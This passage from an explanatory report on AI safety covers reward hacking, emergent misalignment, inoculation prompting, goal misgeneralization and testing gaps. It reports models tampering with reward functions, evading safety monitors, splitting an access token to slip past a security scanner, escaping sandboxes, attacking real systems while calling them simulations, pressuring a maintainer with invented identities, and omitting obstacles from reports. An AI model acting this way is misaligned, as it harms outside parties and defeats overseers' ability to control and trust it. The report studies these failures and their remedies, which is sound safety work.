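The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. Golechha and colleagues also found little increase in GPT-OSS-120B when they gave it hints, so the two studies roughly agree about the model they share. Yudelson and Ivanov produced emergent misalignment in both of their models through imitation training, so both are capable of it. They suggest that a model given documents or hints may learn reward hacking as a single, disreputable trait, whereas a model that finds the tricks by itself learns them as separate techniques. Their training may also have been too short or too narrow.

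The published results may make the effect look more common than it is. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report knew of several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way that had failed and had not been published.

### Training on 80 flawed environments

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment that was closer to an ordinary training run gone wrong. Anthropic trained a model about the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own environments where either a model had cheated during a real run or a review had found that cheating was possible.

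Anthropic tested the resulting model in simulated computer systems, where another language model supplied the result of every action. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked internal systems and those of outside organisations. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations, and none of the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

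The model's reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader or getting a high score. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour could not earn more reward. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. Ordinary alignment tests could therefore easily miss the problem, since many of them have no score for the model to pursue.

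The earlier checkpoint is a useful comparison, but it had also had less reinforcement learning of any kind. The released models partly address this problem because they completed full training runs without becoming as dangerous, although their training differed in other ways. The experiment also used flawed environments much more heavily than the production mix Anthropic had reviewed that spring.

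Anthropic considers cheating in training a plausible contributor to the security incidents of that summer, but not the only cause. In a later assessment, it investigated why Mythos 5 had used biased reasoning to dismiss signs that its targets were real. It found no single cause, and such reasoning had not become more common over the training runs. We would expect an increase if rewards had been directly teaching the model to reason this way.

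### Explanations for the spread

A model rewarded for cheating may have learned to seek reward, which OpenAI defines as forming an idea of what the grader rewards and acting on it, whether the model wants approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. It may instead have learned something about itself, moving from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", as Golechha and colleagues describe it. Or it may have learned only habits that appear in settings like those in training.

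| What the model learned | Result it explains best | Result it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for reward | The August 2026 model misbehaved for a grader but seemed aligned without one | The November 2025 model weakened a safety tool, although this earned it no obvious reward |
| A self-image as a cheat | The November 2025 model became deceptive in many unrelated ways | Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated often but otherwise behaved normally |
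| Habits tied to test-like settings | Safety training in chat left programming behaviour misaligned | The August 2026 model attacked systems unlike its training tasks |

None of these results settles the question. A reward-seeking model might weaken a safety tool to preserve its chances of cheating later, and a habit can carry over to many situations if the model treats them as similar. Different training runs may also produce different combinations. Yudelson and Ivanov favour the idea of a toolkit of tricks because their models often tried one familiar exploit and then stopped. In a maze task, the models had access to the file that computed the score and could easily have gamed it, but they rarely looked for it.

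A developer could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model four versions of a task, each with the same opportunity to misbehave. For example, the invoicing agent could have the chance to falsely tell a customer that it has sent an invoice. In two versions, the developer would tell the model that a program scores the customer's satisfaction, and the other two would have no score. One version in each pair would look like a coding task from training, and the other like an ordinary email. A reward-seeker should lie mainly when there is a score, and a model whose habit is limited to tasks like those in training should lie mainly when the task looks like code. A model that has become generally deceptive should lie in all four versions.

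The announcement would have to make clear what earns a high score. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their cheating models that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to act ethically, possibly because it acted as if the evaluation rewarded good behaviour. The differences were small, and the researchers tested this on only one cheating model.

### Repairing tasks and widening alignment training

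Closing the loopholes is the most direct remedy, because the agent then gets no reward for cheating. When Jose and Stastny did this in their environment, reinforcement learning did not produce the misalignment they saw in models that cheated.

When developers can't close a loophole, they can penalise the cheating they detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested penalties and other methods on a 4-billion-parameter model. In one environment the model could overwrite its tests, and in another it earned part of its reward by flattering users who asked medical questions. The best methods performed about as well as training without the loophole. But these methods, like the alarm-based penalties for long tasks, may teach the model to avoid detection.

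Alignment training works better when it covers the kinds of work the agent will do. The November 2025 study found that chat-based safety training left the agent misaligned. More diverse safety training worked, according to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the study. Anthropic's August study found that adding alignment environments could substantially reduce both cheating and reward-seeking. Developers should keep some kinds of task out of this training so that they can test whether the improvement carries over.

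### Permitting the shortcut during training

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the loophole open but tells the model during training that using it is acceptable. Jose and Stastny, for example, added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt. Developers remove the permission when they deploy the model. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so rewarding the cheating should do less to make the model dishonest in general.

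A simplified calculation shows why the instruction could matter so much. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an assistant is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy assistant cheats 90 percent of the time whatever the prompt says. A trustworthy one cheats more or less often depending on the prompt. If we see the assistant cheat, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is untrustworthy:

| Prompt | Chance that a trustworthy assistant cheats | Chance that an assistant that cheated is untrustworthy |
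|---|---|---|
| Forbids cheating | 2% | 31% |
| Does not mention it | 10% | 8% |
| Permits it | 80% | 1.1% |

Models don't literally perform this calculation, and the numbers are invented. But it would explain the surprising result from November 2025 that training with strict warnings against cheating produced far more misalignment, while permission to cheat greatly reduced it. The calculation also suggests that permission may help less if the model has mainly learned to seek reward, because the cheating still earns a high score.

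Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in real Claude training, as a precaution in case it misses some reward hacking. Jose and Stastny's results support this practice, since their inoculated models still learned to cheat but had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues couldn't confirm the benefit. They tried six prompts on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and the most misaligned models on two important tests were ones trained with inoculation prompts. However, they had used a KL penalty, which they later suspected of reducing emergent misalignment, so this run may not have been a good test.

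Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse and told their models that cheating was unacceptable. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, with no increase in broader misalignment. They introduced the warning only after the model had learned to cheat, and trained with it for about 50 more updates. In the transcripts they read, the model never mentioned the warning, so the model may have learned to ignore it.

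Inoculating a model by permitting cheating in the training prompt can make the cheating worse. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, models learned to cheat soonest when the prompt encouraged it. In Anthropic's experiments with imitation training, inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful prompts. Developers also have to know in advance which behaviour to permit.

The permission can itself become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for them. When they then used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned responses 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Similar or opposite prompts caused no misalignment in the model trained on GPT-4.1's own answers.

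Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, so the lower figure may be the better guide, although these experiments used only imitation. Training on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the model with the original prompt, with variations on it, and with no inoculation prompt.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could give a model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning begins, so that the permission would still apply in later training the developers don't control. They trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking and kept this view when they challenged it.

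But after the model learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its combined scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The documents may have strengthened a link between cheating and misalignment that the model had already learned in pretraining.

In another experiment, documents linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, which the model did not already associate with it. Once the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions shifted as the documents described. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one. They tested one model and a fairly small set of documents, and a larger or more specific set might work better. Interviewing the models before reinforcement learning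 would still have been misleading, because the model that was more approving of harmless-sounding reward hacking became the more misaligned one when it learned to cheat.

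## Testing whether trained behaviour holds in real use

An agent can behave well in every training environment and every developer test, and still fail when users give it work that neither included. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) together include an example of each main difference between training and use.

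| What changes | A case |
|---|---|
| Users and tools | OpenAI staff told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the files for the task said to publish them on GitHub. The model published them on GitHub. |
| Length of the task | OpenAI's models became worse at remembering their instructions as tasks grew longer. |
| Stakes | In training, Claude Mythos 5 paid with a colleague's card in a mock ticket shop. In a later incident, it used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database. |
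| Other agents | Claude Opus 4.7 took on the same task as OpenAI's model, found the solution that model had published, and used it. |
| Facts | In a simulated test, a model took certificates dated 2026 as a sign of fakery because it believed the year was 2025. |
| Test or real work | Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. |

These differences add to the shift that training itself causes by changing what the policy does.

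### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in a new situation. They used CoinRun, an arcade-style game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random place the agent could reach.

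The trained agents got through the new levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. This behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds. Further experiments suggested that the agents had learned to move right rather than to look for the wall. In a related maze game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 percent of 102 trials.

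An agent that dies or gets stuck has a different problem, a failure of capability. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an episode τ. One averages over the goals R that an agent might have, and the other over fixed rules d that pursue no goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) P(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) P(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new situation and its behaviour is, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal (p_agent) than if it is following an arbitrary rule (p_device). For example, an agent with the goal of moving right is likely to run past every obstacle to the end of the level, which an arbitrary rule is unlikely to produce.

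The reward in this experiment was correct because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But moving right led to the coin in every training level, so a policy of seeking the coin and a policy of moving right could earn identical rewards. Which one the agent learned depended on which was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn unintended goals when those goals are simpler than the intended ones or give more frequent feedback. For example, an agent can make progress to the right at nearly every step, but it reaches the coin only once.

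Goal generalization improved greatly when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. Suppose a policy that only moves right misses the coin in half of those levels. It then earns an average of 9.9 points per level instead of 10. A small but nonzero difference in reward can therefore be enough. The original training levels varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, but this did not help because the coin never moved.

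### Separating the cues for a language-model agent

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, where a reckless act harms nobody, and Mythos 5 sometimes used this as an excuse. Anthropic thinks such training may have biased its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

In one of the cybersecurity exercises that mistakenly gave Claude models internet access, Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation.

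Anthropic then restarted the models from points in their transcripts with one piece of evidence changed, much as Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. Here the changes showed what its behaviour depended on:

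| Change to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Replays in which it acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record shows that the business has existed for years | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system says that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibits access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, but assumed it had permission to attack. Stating the limits of the task would probably have prevented this attack.

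In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Kumari describes the follow-up that Anthropic and the institute published on 23 October in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The institute found that Mythos 5 continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. So a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour.

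This evidence isolates goal misgeneralization less well than CoinRun does, because some of the training rewards were wrong. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to break out of test environments, although biased reasoning did not become more common during training. The incidents may therefore result from both wrong feedback and poor generalization. To separate the two, researchers would have to train a language-model agent with a checker they knew to be sound.

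### What the tests missed, and what they caught

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a general-purpose model that works autonomously for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. In the GitHub case in the table above, for example, it was working inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could publish its results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

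In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. The company paused access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards.

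Anthropic found no sign of misbehaviour this severe when it audited Mythos 5 before release. The model had scored about as well as its predecessor on alignment tests. None of those tests included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, along with a test in which agents can't finish an ordinary coding task without probing the limits of a sandbox.

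| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all of these scenarios, but its figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the cybersecurity runs. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other. These percentages don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because another model was trying to provoke them.

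Internal tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, a day before a conference where developers expected major announcements. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the company did so because the model did not stay within its scope and authorisation well enough and did not meet OpenAI's standard for telling users about the work it had done. Her explanation includes no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

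Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work, which is close to one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6, it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than the cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

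### When a model recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is a mixture:

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

where r is the share of tests it recognises. Suppose that it never misbehaves in a test it recognises. The failure rate in real use is then the measured rate divided by 1 − r.

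Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its measured failure rate will be lower than its true one. If these two models mentioned every test they recognised, their true rates would be about 1.2 and 1.8 times the measured ones, which is a manageable correction. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognised 99 percent of tests, the true rate would be 100 times the measured one, and if it recognised all of them, no number of tests would reveal its failures. A fall in mentions could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it writes about them less.

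Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In every Anthropic cybersecurity run where the model took severely harmful actions, it had treated something about the situation as fake. When this happens, tests overstate the danger in situations the model recognises as real, but they show what it may do if it mistakes real work for a test. Developers therefore need to run the same task with and without signs of a test and report the results separately.

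Tests based on real work are harder for an agent to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment, based on internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The simulation covers only the kinds of work that OpenAI's staff do.

### What 3,000 clean tests leave open

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. By the same rule as for 300 samples, the developers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate on work like the tests is at most about 0.1 percent. If people use the agent 10 million times, it could still fail up to about 10,000 times.

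Suppose 1 percent of real uses involve a situation missing from the tests, such as a tool that stops working halfway through a task, and the agent fails in 20 percent of those cases. This adds 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20,000 failures, twice the number expected from the tests.

| Testing | Most failures expected in familiar situations | Failures in the missing situation |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean tests | 10,000 | 20,000 |
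| 30,000 clean tests | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Ten times as many tests of the same kind would not reveal any of the 20,000 failures. But if the developers had drawn their 3,000 tests at random from real use, about 30 would have involved the missing situation, and they would have expected six failures. The chance of seeing none would have been 0.25 percent. If they knew what was missing, 14 tests of that situation would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

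A new agent has no record of real use to sample from, and people will use it differently once they learn what it can do. The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. A situation that arises in one in a million uses hardly affects the total, even if the agent would delete a hospital's records in it. Developers have to test for such cases deliberately, because random sampling would almost certainly miss them. OpenAI added in a September update to the GPT-6 Astra system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

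### Four ways to narrow the gap

| Remedy | What developers must know beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a wider range of situations | Which features always occurred together in training | More environments to build and audit |
| Train on reasons as well as examples | Which principles should decide new cases | The reasons may conflict with the rewards |
| Detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help | Which mistakes would be serious | Interruptions and delay |
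| Release in stages and build tests from failures | How to notice a failure and stop it | The first failures happen in real use |

Wider training works by creating situations in which pursuing the intended goal earns a different reward from pursuing its substitutes, as the randomly placed coins did. Slight variation may not be enough, however. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal moved within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

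The evidence from language models is also encouraging. On Anthropic's 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, most of its older models averaged between 4 and 6, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour when it trained them, so the improvement came from changes made for other reasons, which it suspects were better environments and more alignment training. Progress was not steady, though, since Mythos 5 scored worse than Mythos Preview.

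It is hard to know what to vary. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three to five tines may not recognise one with two, even if its training covered many lighting conditions. The essay recommends varying both the decisions an agent has to make and the circumstances around them. For example, a user might argue persuasively that the agent should copy itself out of its developer's control. There will also be conflicts that developers don't think to include.

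Training on reasons is meant to clarify what an agent should learn from examples. An agent that has seen only examples of asking before deleting files might learn to ask whenever it sees the word "delete". If training also explains that some losses can't be undone, the agent has a reason to ask before it sends a payment. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes extending this to an agent's reasoning about its own goals, so that it doesn't later argue itself out of them.

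The essay offers arguments for this but no experiment, and it warns that the method could backfire. If most of the training rewards behaviour that contradicts the explanations, a model that reasons well may conclude that the explanations are false. Jose and Stastny's experiments suggest a similar limit, since synthetic documents could add an association more easily than override an existing one. A model may also know the reason for a behaviour and still not act on it. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that going ahead could cause harm, but did so anyway. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model on the same decisions, explain the decisions to only one of them, and compare the copies on kinds of decision that neither had seen.

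**Asking for help** doesn't require developers to predict the unfamiliar situation, but the agent has to notice it, which can be hard even when the evidence is plain. After long testing whether the internet it could reach was real, one of Anthropic's internal models concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown single tool results from that model's incident without the preceding transcript. They were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system than the model had been at the time. A second copy that sees only the evidence might therefore detect unfamiliar situations better than the agent itself.

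An outside program can also make sure the user is asked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has a classifier that blocks risky actions and asks the user after three blocks in a row. When Anthropic ran it on the incident transcripts, it blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's, possibly because that episode closely resembled a normal exercise. An agent also needs a working way to ask. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it. The command failed because of a configuration error, as did seven later attempts to give up. The model eventually broke into another organisation's system.

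When should an agent ask? If p is the chance that going ahead would be a mistake, H is the cost of that mistake and c is the cost of a question, asking is worthwhile when

p > c/H

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess would produce a bad heading that takes ten minutes to fix, the agent should ask only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. If a wrong guess would delete backups that take 500 hours to replace, it should ask when the chance of being wrong is above 1 in 6,000.

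An agent that asks too often costs more than time, because people stop reading the questions. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 actions are dangerous:

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions it asks about | 950 | 700 |
| Safe actions it asks about | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of questions that people read properly | 50% | 100% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 475 | 700 |

The broad rule detects more of the dangerous actions but prevents fewer of them. These numbers are invented, and the share of questions people read would have to be measured. Users may also dislike the interruptions. OpenAI describes a compromise in which GPT-6 Astra, when used in Codex, can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. The model must still recognise which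 decisions are consequential.

**Staged release** gives the agent to a small group first, so that real use reveals situations nobody thought to test. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the model's failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole episode and can pause it. OpenAI reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It then replayed a small set of tasks where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

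OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. But one was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

A small release stage can miss rare failures. If the agent fails once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while 10 million uses would produce around 100 failures. A trial with employees can also miss failures because employees make different requests than the public does. Once developers train on a test built from a failure, passing it no longer shows that the agent will handle similar situations, so they should keep some variations of the test out of training. Failures in the first stage have real consequences, so that stage should exclude work in which a single mistake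 can't be undone.

### Do intentions generalise as well as skills?

Some people expect capable models to generalise their developers' intentions well, since a model that understands a new situation should also understand what its developers would want there. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to how people can apply their values to a new situation once they understand it, but adds that this seems true only of some people and some situations.

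The opposing argument is that real-world feedback corrects an agent's lack of skill but not a wrong goal. If an agent miscalculates the load on a bridge, its simulation fails, which gives it a reason to look for the mistake. An agent whose goal is to move right has met that goal when it reaches the wall, so nothing prompts it to reconsider. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

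Anthropic's results suggest that greater capability neither reliably improves nor reliably worsens a model's intentions. Mythos 5 was newer than Opus 4.6 but about four times as likely to take a severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of the models it compared, did much better than Mythos 5. Better training environments are a more likely explanation than capability, although Anthropic changed too much between models to be sure.

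For a developer deciding whether to release an agent, the concern that skills transfer further than goals is the more important one. OpenAI's earlier models also tried to follow the instruction to publish on GitHub, but they couldn't get out of the sandbox. The newer model misunderstood what its users wanted in the same way, but it had the skill to get out. Even if a more capable agent misunderstands its users less often, each misunderstanding can do more damage. Skilful work in a new setting is also not evidence that the agent has the right goal there, since the CoinRun agents were skilful while pursuing the wrong goal.
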